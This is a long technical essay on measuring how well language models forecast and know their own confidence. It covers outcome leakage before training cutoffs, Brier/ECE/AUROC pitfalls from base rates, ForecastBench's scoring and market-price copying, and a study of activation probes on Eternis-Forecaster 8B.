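Researchers can observe the measured error m, but not the honest error m₀ or the leakage L. After the cutoff L is zero, so m equals m₀. But m₀ can change over time, because legitimate knowledge does, so its value after the cutoff doesn't determine its value before. If the measured Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, the honest score might also be 0.15, with no leakage, or it might be 0.22, with leakage of 0.07, and the data would be identical. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone are consistent with any average leakage from 0 to 1 − m, which is 0.85 here, and that collecting more questions doesn't narrow the range.

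The upper end is unrealistic because it requires a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. Capping the honest error at 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, would still leave a range from 0 to 0.10. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, because leakage and a change in honest error could cancel out.

Li, Wang and colleagues told the models to use nothing after January 2023, so a model that drew on later background knowledge broke the instruction just as one that recalled the outcome did. Their conclusion that the instruction fails therefore stands. But the remaining gap may reflect both kinds of knowledge, so it doesn't measure how much the models gained from remembering outcomes.

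### How a partial memory inflates the score

Zhang and Stadie also derive how much leakage improves the score on a single question. Let H be the model's honest forecast, Y the outcome (0 or 1) and w the strength of the leak, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete recall. They assume that the leak pulls the forecast part of the way from H to Y:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Subtracting Y from both sides gives the error of the leaked forecast:

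P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y)

Squaring it gives (1 − w)²b0, where b0 = (H − Y)² is the honest forecast's squared error. The inflation is the difference between the honest and leaked errors:

b0 − (1 − w)²b0 = b0·w(2 − w)

With complete recall, w is 1 and the inflation is b0, all of the honest error. With w = 0.5, the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, and the inflation is b0 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 75% of b0. For example, a model that would honestly give 40% to an event that then happens has a squared error of 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 moves its forecast to 70%, which cuts the error to 0.09 and changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes".

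The formula also shows that leakage matters most when the outcome was surprising. If the honest forecast was 90% and the event happened, b0 is 0.01, and even complete recall barely improves the score. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open Qwen model, each on 95 million tokens that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. They varied how many times the outcome appeared. With no reports, the copies performed about equally. With 64 per question, the copy that had read the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 better. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions, where the model seemed to learn less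 from the reports. The experiment can't test the assumption that leaks always move forecasts towards the truth, because all the planted reports were accurate.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Researchers can't detect the inflation from the scores alone, so they need outside information about how well the model would have done without already knowing the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie offer two sources of this information.

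One check uses the exact training cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date measures the leakage just before it. This assumes that the date is right and that nothing else, such as the mix of questions, changes abruptly at the same point. The jump does not measure leakage on much older questions unless researchers also assume that the trend after the cutoff holds for earlier dates.

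The jump can be smaller than the true gain, because the web contains little text about events from the last weeks before the cutoff. It can also be larger, as in the experiment with the two Qwen copies, where the jump was 0.052 but the true average gain was only 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The model learned to lean towards "no", which lowered its accuracy after the cutoff, where more answers were "yes".

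The other source is a comparison model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Researchers measure how much each model's error rises from before the cutoff to after it, and subtract:

inflation = (rise in the tested model's error) − (rise in the comparison model's error)

If the tested model's Brier score goes from 0.15 on the earlier questions to 0.21 on the later ones, and the comparison model's goes from 0.20 to 0.23, the inflation is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. Without leakage, the tested model would then have scored 0.18 on the earlier questions. The models needn't be equally good, but this assumes that without leakage their errors would have risen by the same amount. A weak comparison model may benefit little from fresh knowledge, so its error hardly rises and the method wrongly counts the difference as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie compared a much newer Qwen model with the old GPT-3.5 Turbo,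 the estimated inflation was 0.055. With GPT-5, a closer match, they found no significant inflation in the Qwen model or in four others.

Those results don't rule out that some of the five models already knew some outcomes, because the tests could reliably detect inflation only above a threshold, which ranged from 0.046 to 0.098 depending on the model. Those thresholds are about as large as the gaps that caused the false alarms.

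One test did find leakage. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts are free of leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived forecasts from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 fell by 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates where there should have been none. The leak is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

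### What leakage does to a probe

A probe may learn to detect whether the model is recalling an answer instead of judging whether the answer is right. If the model has memorized some of the outcomes in the test set, such a probe would appear to judge answers very well, because recalled answers are usually right.

For example, a model might remember the outcomes of 60 questions in a 300-question test and get them all right, but have no information about the other 240 and get half of them right. A probe that detects only recall would assign 100% to the 60 and 50% to the rest. It would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.24 for giving every answer the average accuracy of 60%. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, would be 0.67. But on the 240 questions that required a forecast, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

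A model can also remember an outcome without using it. Liu and colleagues call the stored fact memorisation and its use in a forecast leakage, so they test for leakage only after checking that the model can recall the outcome when no date limit applies. In *FinCutBench*, for example, when GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share, it came close for 87% of those published before its knowledge ran out and 31% of those published after. When it had to forecast the earnings from older financial data, its errors didn't grow significantly more than those of a much older model. That is reassuring about the forecasts, but a probe reads the activations directly and might pick up a memory that the forecast didn't use.

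Researchers can check for recall by comparing the probe's performance on questions whose outcomes the model is more and less likely to have memorized. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does something similar for financial forecasts. It estimates how likely the model is to have learned each company's later result in training, then tests whether the forecasts are more accurate where that likelihood is high. If a probe's advantage disappears on the questions whose outcomes are least likely to have been memorized, it was probably detecting recall.

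Another useful control is to compare different answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can score well across many questions just by detecting which ones are hard. A probe could do the same by detecting which questions the model remembers. Neither signal helps it choose between two answers to one question. A probe could still pass this control if the activations showed which of the two answers the model remembered.

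### Practical rules

The safest start date for test questions is the model's release date, which Chandak and colleagues used for Qwen3. Most companies that sell access to a model keep each version's weights fixed, but Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models available only through a company's servers. Researchers should therefore use a dated version and check that no system prompt supplies recent news.

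If that leaves too few questions, Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. Two months might not have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated cutoff was in February but whose measured knowledge may have extended to about June. Its release date, 9 July, would have been safe. Cutoffs are also moving closer to release dates, so a buffer often saves little time compared with using the release date.

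Researchers should keep a question only if they could have verified every possible answer by the scoring date. They should prefer questions that people wrote before the event. If a language model wrote the questions afterwards, researchers can test them with little compute by having a small classifier with no access to news predict the answers. A score well above chance means that the wording reveals answers.

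A system that searches the web should search a copy saved before the forecast date, as El Lahib and colleagues recommend. Ranking the saved pages with a live search engine brings back some hindsight bias, because today's ranking reflects what later became important.

The same rules apply to a probe's training questions, because a probe that learned to detect recall would make activations look less informative than they are. When researchers can't avoid questions from before the cutoff, they should estimate the inflation with a clean reference and report the smallest inflation their test could have detected.

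## Base rates and the choice of score

Even a test with no leakage can make a readout look better than it is, because some types of event happen far more often than others. A readout that reflects only the type of question can score well without separating right answers from wrong ones within a type. How much this matters depends on which score is used.

### The three scores

Let pᵢ be the readout for question i and yᵢ the outcome, which is 1 or 0. When the readout is confidence in the model's own answer, the correctness label takes the outcome's place. Over N questions, the formula for the Brier score is:

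Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Like the rule that Sarfati and colleagues gave their models, the Brier score is proper, meaning that honest probabilities earn the best expected score.

To calculate ECE, researchers sort the readouts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose bin m holds nₘ readouts. Let confₘ be their average and accₘ the share of them with outcome 1. Then:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

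A single average can hide where confidence and accuracy differ. Dai and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a reliability diagram, which plots the accuracy in each bin (accₘ) against the average confidence in that bin (confₘ). A perfectly calibrated readout follows the diagonal.

AUROC uses only the order of the readouts. It compares every case with outcome 1 to every case with outcome 0 and counts how often the first has the higher readout, with half credit for ties:

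AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the readout of a randomly chosen case with outcome 1, and s₀ that of a randomly chosen case with outcome 0.

AUROC and Brier score can disagree sharply. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752 at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Half of the hypotheses were supported, and the models' Brier scores were no better than that of a forecaster who always gave 50%. The models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their stated probabilities leaned away from the base rate and took only a handful of values. Telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly and made their ranking worse.

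### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination with a third quantity that has nothing to do with the forecaster. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review a way of separating them that dates from 1973. Group the questions by the readout they received. Let fₖ be the readout in group k, dₖ the share of that group with outcome 1, and d the share across all questions, which is the base rate. Then:

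Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − dₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(dₖ − d)²

uncertainty = d(1 − d)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the readout sorts questions into groups whose outcome rates differ. The equation is exact only if all the readouts in a group are identical, so it becomes an approximation when researchers round different readouts into the same bin.

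Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and it depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 for a set of questions where half the events happen and 0.0475 for a set where 5% do. A Brier score of 0.0475 would therefore be excellent on the first set but show no skill on the second, so researchers can't directly compare Brier scores from different sets of questions.

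The uncertainty term in the Brier score is the same for all forecasters who answer the same questions. Two forecasters with equal Brier scores can still differ, with one better calibrated and the other better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't.

### The 100 cardinals

The less useful of two forecasts can be the better calibrated one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question per cardinal on whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Exactly one of the 100 becomes pope, so the ECE is 0.

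Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Anyone who wanted to know the next pope would prefer this forecast, but it is worse calibrated. Of the cardinals given 10%, one in five became pope, and of those given 0.5%, none did. If each value has its own bin, the ECE is:

0.05 × |0.20 − 0.10| + 0.95 × |0 − 0.005| = 0.00975

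The gap is small in absolute terms, but ranking by ECE would put the uninformative forecast first. The front-runner forecast does better on the other two scores. Its Brier score is (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²)/100 = 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the forecast of 1%. It ranks the pope above 95 cardinals and ties him with the other four, so its AUROC is 97/99, or 0.98. The forecast of 1% has an AUROC of 0.5.

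ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal-width bins, all the front-runner forecasts fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1. Their average, 0.975%, is almost the same as the 1% of cardinals who became pope, so the ECE drops to 0.00025. A single conclave is also too little evidence to judge calibration. The share of front-runners elected can only be 0% or 20%, so a forecast of 10% can't look calibrated even if it would match the frequency over many conclaves.

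### When recognising the type is enough

Base rates can also make a readout look better than it is on the Brier score and AUROC. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions about rare events, of which 5 resolve "yes", and 100 that are like coin flips, of which 50 resolve "yes". A readout that can't tell questions of the same type apart gives 0.05 to every rare-event question and 0.50 to every coin-flip question.

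Its ECE is 0, because 5% of the questions given 0.05 resolve "yes" and 50% of those given 0.50 do.

The readout is off by 0.95 on five of the rare-event questions and by 0.05 on the other 95, so its Brier score there is (5 × 0.9025 + 95 × 0.0025)/100 = 0.0475. Its score on the coin flips is 0.25, and the average over both types is 0.149. Of the 200 questions, 55 (27.5%) resolve "yes", so a forecaster who always gives 0.275 has a Brier score of 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.199. Both the readout and this constant forecast are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference of 0.051 is resolution, which comes from the readout giving different probabilities to the two types of question.

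For AUROC, there are 55 × 145 = 7,975 pairs of one "yes" and one "no" question. They divide as follows:

- In 50 × 95 = 4,750 pairs, a coin flip that resolved "yes" meets a rare event that didn't happen. The readout ranks these correctly.
- In 5 × 50 = 250 pairs, a rare event that happened meets a coin flip that resolved "no". The readout ranks these wrongly.
- In 5 × 95 + 50 × 50 = 2,975 pairs, both questions are of the same type. These are ties and earn half credit.

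The AUROC is (4,750 + 1,487.5)/7,975 = 0.78. Within each type every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The last row of the table adds a readout with some skill. It gives 0.7 to 50 of the coin flips, 35 of which resolve "yes", and 0.3 to the other 50, 15 of which resolve "yes". It still gives 0.05 to every rare event.

| Readout | ECE | Brier | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, rare events | AUROC, coin flips |
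|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.275 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recognises the type | 0 | 0.149 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recognises the type and has some skill on coin flips | 0 | 0.129 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Recognising the type raises the overall AUROC by 0.28, and the skill adds only another 0.06. A researcher who looked only at the overall AUROC would think both readouts were good.

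The same numbers apply to a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is right. If the model says "no" to every rare event, it's right 95 times out of 100, and on the coin flips it's right 50 times out of 100. A probe that detects only the type of question outputs 0.95 or 0.50 and again has an AUROC of 0.78. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROCs for confidence methods on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, so this probe's score would look respectable.

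### How mixing questions distorts AUROC

The pairs in the example show where the problem comes from. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the overall AUROC as a weighted average:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group. In the worked example, it is 2,975/7,975, or 37%. The AUROC is 0.5 within groups and 0.95 between them, so the weighted average is 0.78.

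Each of Bulut's groups consists of a model's repeated attempts at one problem. If the model attempts each problem only once, λ is 0, and a readout can get a high AUROC just by detecting which problems are easy. On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the responses.

Having a model attempt each question several times doesn't help unless researchers separately score pairs of responses to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of the pairs still joined responses to different questions. One readout had an AUROC of 0.799 overall, but only 0.583 on pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question.

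Mixing groups can also make a good readout look bad. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a readout that ranks every right answer above every wrong one within each of three groups. But it also ranks all of group 3 above all of group 2, and all of group 2 above all of group 1. When the groups are the same size and half the answers in each group are right, a third of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer come from the same group, and the readout ranks all of them correctly. It ranks half of the other pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. A cruder readout that scores 0.71 on any mixture would score higher overall, despite scoring lower in every group.

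They then looked for such reversals in real data, comparing 35 uncertainty methods on one language model's 11,019 answers to four sets of questions. For 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on all four sets but lost on some mixture of them. Most pairs didn't reverse, and some of the mixtures may never occur in practice. Still, a ranking of readouts by overall AUROC holds only for the mixture of questions used to measure it.

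### Controls for base rates

The simplest control is to calculate AUROC within each type of question and average the results. This removes any credit for recognising the type. It can overcorrect, because a user who applies one confidence threshold to every question benefits from knowing that some types are easier. Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which use the score should represent. Testers interested in whether a readout tracks the model's knowledge should report both this average and the AUROC over all questions.

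Question types can be too broad or too narrow. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, calculated base rates for the ForecastBench questions that come from databases. One source, ACLED, counts violent events and protests around the world. Its questions about a tenfold spike almost never resolved "yes", while 23% of those about any increase did. If the questions were split only by source, a readout could raise its AUROC just by telling these two kinds apart. Very narrow types each contain few events, so their AUROCs are noisy.

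Another control is to report the gain over a base-rate forecaster. Nel uses the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier / (d(1 − d))

A skill of 0 means the readout is no better than the base rate, and 1 means it is perfect. In the worked example, the readout that recognises the type has a skill of 1 − 0.149/0.199 = 25%. But if the comparison forecaster also knows the base rate of each type, it scores 0.149 too, and the skill is 0. The readout with some real ability still has a skill of 13%. The second comparison is fairer, and the base rates should come from questions that resolved before the test.

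When the whole test shares a single base rate, the skill score also depends on how the questions are worded, because the wording determines which outcome counts as "yes". Merkle and Hartman raise this problem for tournaments that mix topics. Suppose the researchers reword 50 of the rare-event questions to ask whether the event will fail to happen, and two of those 50 events happen. Then 101 of the 200 questions resolve "yes", and uncertainty rises from 0.199 to 0.25. The readout's forecasts are equivalent and its Brier score is still 0.149, but its skill rises from 25% to 40%. Merkle and Hartman suggest averaging over the possible ways of matching one question's outcomes to another's. Labels that record whether the model's answer was right avoid the problem, since "right" means the same thing on every question.

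The Brier score also gives rare events little weight, as Paleka and colleagues show with the same mixture of 5% and 50% questions. A forecaster who predicted the rare events perfectly but knew nothing about the 50% questions would score 0.125. One who knew nothing about the rare events but cut the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 would get about 0.1, a better (lower) score. They recommend also reporting the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily, so a few wrongly resolved questions can distort it.

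### Recalibrating by source

A model may be overconfident on one source of questions and underconfident on another, and a single rescaling can't correct both. It can also make forecasts worse where the base rate is extreme. For example, pulling all forecasts towards 50% to correct overconfidence on elections would also raise good forecasts of 1% for events that almost never happen.

Murphy's solution adds an adjustment for each source s:

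p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b + δₛ)

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid function σ. The numbers a and b are the same for all sources, and δₛ shifts the forecasts for one source up or down. A penalty on large values of δₛ stops the method from fitting noise in sources with few questions. To adjust the forecast for each question, Murphy fits these numbers on all the other questions.

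Murphy tested this on the backtest of 791 outcomes described earlier. The scores use the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. For Gemini 3.1 Pro without search, but with base rates and market prices in its prompt, one shared rescaling changed the score from 65.3 to 65.1. Adding the adjustments by source raised it to 68.0. For Murphy's full forecasting system, which searches the web and averages five attempts, neither kind of rescaling made a significant difference overall.

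Recalibrating separately by source can raise AUROC even when the readout is uninformative because, unlike a shared rescaling, it can change the order of the readouts. For example, a readout that gives 0.5 to all 200 questions in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.50. Recalibrating it by type, with δ at −2.94 for the rare events and 0 for the coin flips, turns it into the readout that recognises the type and raises its AUROC to 0.78, although the original readout contributed no information. Researchers who recalibrate by source should therefore compare the result with a base-rate forecaster that has the same information about sources.

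Another option is to remove the differences between groups. Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each readout with its rank within its own group, fitting the adjustment on separate data, and all 66 reversals disappeared. However, the adjusted readout can no longer show that some groups are easier than others.

### The mix of questions on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a live test with 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). The other half are dataset questions, which the benchmark generates from templates and five regularly updated data sources. The overall score gives each half equal weight.

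Base rates on the dataset questions vary enormously, as Murphy's calculations show:

| Source | What the question asks | Share resolving "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Will conflict events rise tenfold? | 0.00 |
| ACLED | Will they increase at all? | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia | Will a chess player's rating rise by at least 1%? | 0.01 |
| Wikipedia | Will a swimmer still hold a world record? | 0.99 |
| FRED (US economic data) | Will the figure rise? | 0.42 |
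| Yahoo Finance | Will the share price rise? | 0.58 |

All the systems Murphy compared did well on ACLED and Wikipedia, where extreme base rates make many questions easy, but did no better than chance on share prices. A forecaster's score therefore depends heavily on how many questions come from each source. In an early count that Paleka and colleagues cite, ACLED supplied 3,220 of 6,402 questions.

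Murphy also built a baseline without AI that submits the market price for market questions and the base rate for dataset questions. It scored 69.9 on the Brier Index, while four leading AI systems scored between 69.5 and 70.8. None of the four differed significantly from the baseline overall, though GPT-5 and Grok 4.20 beat it on the dataset questions. The baseline had a slight advantage because its base rates came from all available ForecastBench questions, including later ones. Murphy's own system scored 73.8 and was the only one to beat the market price significantly on market questions.

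The index itself is a simple conversion, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced as ForecastBench's main measure:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier) × 100

The index was described as proper, like the Brier score. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, agreed that it isn't strictly proper. On a single event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, but a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. The ranking is unaffected because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

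ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty, since its entrants answer different questions. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from that of the forecast. This controls for base rates well, because the market price already reflects how likely each kind of event is. It also means the score measures improvement on the market, which matters because most of the leading systems can see the price.

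### Why copying a market price looks like skill

Market prices are good forecasts, so a model that repeats them gets good scores for calibration and discrimination. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompt for a market question can include the market price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model, including several newer ones.

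Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that an entrant that always submitted the market price given in the prompt would have scored 70.93 on ForecastBench's market questions in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, which is almost no skill, and a respectable 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93.

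Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they saw, and that none did demonstrably better after correction for multiple tests. But the comparison uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw.

A weaker form of copying is harder to spot. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared a model's forecasts before and after it was shown an outside probability. The correlation between the model's forecasts and the outside probabilities rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the model's Brier score improved slightly, from 0.102 to 0.098. But when the researchers combined the two sets of probabilities, the weight on the model's forecasts fell by about half, which means the forecasts had become less useful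 as a second opinion.

A model that copies a market price may state well-calibrated probabilities without any sense of what it knows. A price in the prompt also affects the model's activations, so a probe may just recover the price. Testers should therefore leave market prices out of the prompt. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead that benchmarks show the price to everyone and score only the improvement on it. Neither approach removes prices that the model saw in training. People began betting on Manifold in May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model could have learned an early forecast long before the outcome was known.

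### What parity with superforecasters shows about confidence

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, are the usual human standard for AI forecasters. In April 2026 they still led the best AI system on ForecastBench's market questions, 80.3 to 75.8, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

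In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI had ranked above them on market questions, a first for AI. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. These p-values don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out.

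The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the AI systems answered different, later questions, so the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus shows that this adjustment lowered the superforecasters' market score from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on the average difficulty of all resolved questions, which had risen.

More direct comparisons give similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant, compared with a lead of 20 a year earlier. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top human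 forecasters on traditional questions. Alexander sees the open problem as how far this ability extends to other kinds of questions, such as conditional questions about what would follow if some other event happened.

The results therefore show that AI systems can state informative probabilities for events that nobody could have memorised. They are weaker evidence about whether a model's confidence is trustworthy. Most of the leading entries are systems that search the web, combine several forecasts and sometimes recalibrate the result, so the final probability may be quite different from what any one model stated. A system can also match a superforecaster's Brier score with worse calibration and better resolution, or the reverse. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts and outcomes, so researchers could calculate calibration and resolution separately for each source.

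ForecastBench also contains only yes/no questions about events, so its scores don't measure whether a model can tell when its own open-ended answers are wrong.

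## What probes have shown on forecasting questions

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues published the most detailed test of probes on post-cutoff questions. They work at Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks, and Eternis, which develops forecasting models. Goodfire's AI research system ran the experiments with human feedback. On the main model, the probe's numbers matched the share of right answers better than stated confidence did, but the probe was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On two other models, the probe did better on both measures, although one of those models may have seen the outcomes in training.

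### The model and its answers

Eternis made the main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, by giving Qwen3-8B more reinforcement learning on OpenForesight's training questions. A typical prompt contains the question, its background and resolution criteria, and passages from five news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

Sarfati and colleagues first varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. As they raised it from 0.2 to 2.0, the average share of a question's ten answers that agreed with each other fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy stayed near 37% until the highest settings, where it fell to 33%, so the model was overconfident at every setting.

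The main test used ten responses to each of the 302 test questions, sampled at a temperature of 1, for a total of 3,020 answers. The probes were trained on one graded answer to each of OpenForesight's roughly 52,000 training questions.

### Three ways of pooling activations

The model computes a list of activations for every token, and a long response has thousands of tokens. A probe needs a single input of fixed size, so the researchers had to combine the lists, a step called pooling. Let xᵢ be the activations at token i, out of N tokens.

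Mean pooling takes the plain average:

z = (1/N) Σ xᵢ

Attention pooling takes a weighted average. The weights depend on a list of numbers q, which the probe learns:

z = Σ aᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

Tokens whose activations line up with q get more weight, so the probe can concentrate on a few informative tokens.

Covariance pooling measures which patterns in the activations occur together. The probe learns 64 patterns l₁ to l₆₄ and another 64 patterns r₁ to r₆₄. For every pair, it averages the product of their strengths over the tokens:

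M(a, b) = (1/N) Σ (lₐ·xᵢ)(r_b·xᵢ)

This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which take the place of z.

For example, suppose a text has two tokens, each with two activations: (1, 0) and (3, 2). Mean pooling gives (2, 1). Attention pooling with q = (1, 0) puts 88% of the weight on the second token and gives about (2.76, 1.76). Covariance pooling, with a pattern l that picks out the first activation and a pattern r that picks out the second, gives (1×0 + 3×2)/2 = 3, which is large because both activations are high at the same token.

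In each design, the last step is the familiar p = σ(w·z + b). Training adjusts all the probe's numbers to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

penalty = −ln p for a right answer

penalty = −ln(1 − p) for a wrong answer

The log loss is 2.30 when a probe gives a wrong answer a 0.9 probability of being right, and 0.92 when it gives 0.6. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so training pushes the probe's probability towards the share of right answers among responses with similar activations.

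The researchers tested probes at every layer, on texts ranging from the prompt alone to the prompt plus all of the reasoning. Probes at layers 19 to 24 ranked answers best. Attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated, so the researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that read nearly the whole response. Pooling affected calibration a great deal, so using activations doesn't guarantee good calibration.

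### The main result

On the 3,020 test answers, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. It was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for stated confidence.

Most of the error in the model's stated confidence was at the top of the scale. Below 50%, its stated confidence was close to how often its answers were right. But the answers it rated at about 75% were right only 44% of the time, and those it rated at 93% were right only 70% of the time. The probe's estimates were close to the actual frequencies across the whole range.

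Even so, stated confidence was informative. Its Brier score was 0.190, better than the roughly 0.233 that a constant forecast of 37%, the model's approximate accuracy, would get. That constant forecast would also have an ECE near 0, so the probe's low ECE is meaningful only alongside its AUROC, which measures how well the probe separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

An ECE of 0.044 is also about as low as this test can measure. If the readouts were spread evenly over ten bins and the ten answers to each question were always all right or all wrong, each bin would hold only about 30 independent questions. Even a perfectly calibrated readout would then have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. The actual chance level is lower because answers to the same question sometimes differ.

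### What recalibrating stated confidence would change

In their forecasting tests, Sarfati and colleagues scored the model's stated confidence as written and, according to their appendices, the probe's raw probabilities without recalibration. This treatment was only superficially equal. The probe had already learned its scale from tens of thousands of labelled answers, because its training penalty rewards matching the observed frequencies, whereas nobody had fitted the stated confidence to those labels.

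A fairer comparison would recalibrate stated confidence on labelled answers, freeze that adjustment, and score both readouts on the test questions. This would take almost no work. The best labels would come from questions that Eternis hadn't used to train the model, such as the 207 in OpenForesight's validation set.

A rough calculation suggests that recalibration could close most of the gap. In the temperature experiment, about 22% of the answers had a stated confidence above 90%. If the share was similar in the main test, these answers contributed about 0.22 × (0.93 − 0.70) = 0.05 to the ECE of 0.093. Lowering their stated confidence to 70% would leave an ECE of about 0.04, close to the probe's.

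The recalibration would have to be flexible enough to lower the high numbers and leave the low ones alone. Murphy's formula without the adjustment for each source turns 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44 when a = 0.73 and b = −1.04, but it would then also lower a stated confidence of 0.30, which was roughly correct, to 0.16. Isotonic regression could avoid this because it can fit any curve that never falls as the readout rises.

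The ECE result alone doesn't show that the activations contain a better estimate than the model states, because the probe's scale came from the labels. Similarly, recalibration could turn a stated 93% into 70%, but that wouldn't mean the 70% was already in the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

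Even with equal AUROCs, the two readouts may carry different information. Each may rank different answers correctly, in which case combining them would give a higher AUROC than either alone. The paper doesn't report a combination, which would be the most direct test of whether the probe adds anything on this model.

Training on outcome labels can also improve a model's stated confidence. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for training Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions. When they rewarded only correctness, the model's average score under the rule described earlier was negative, which is worse than always stating 0%.

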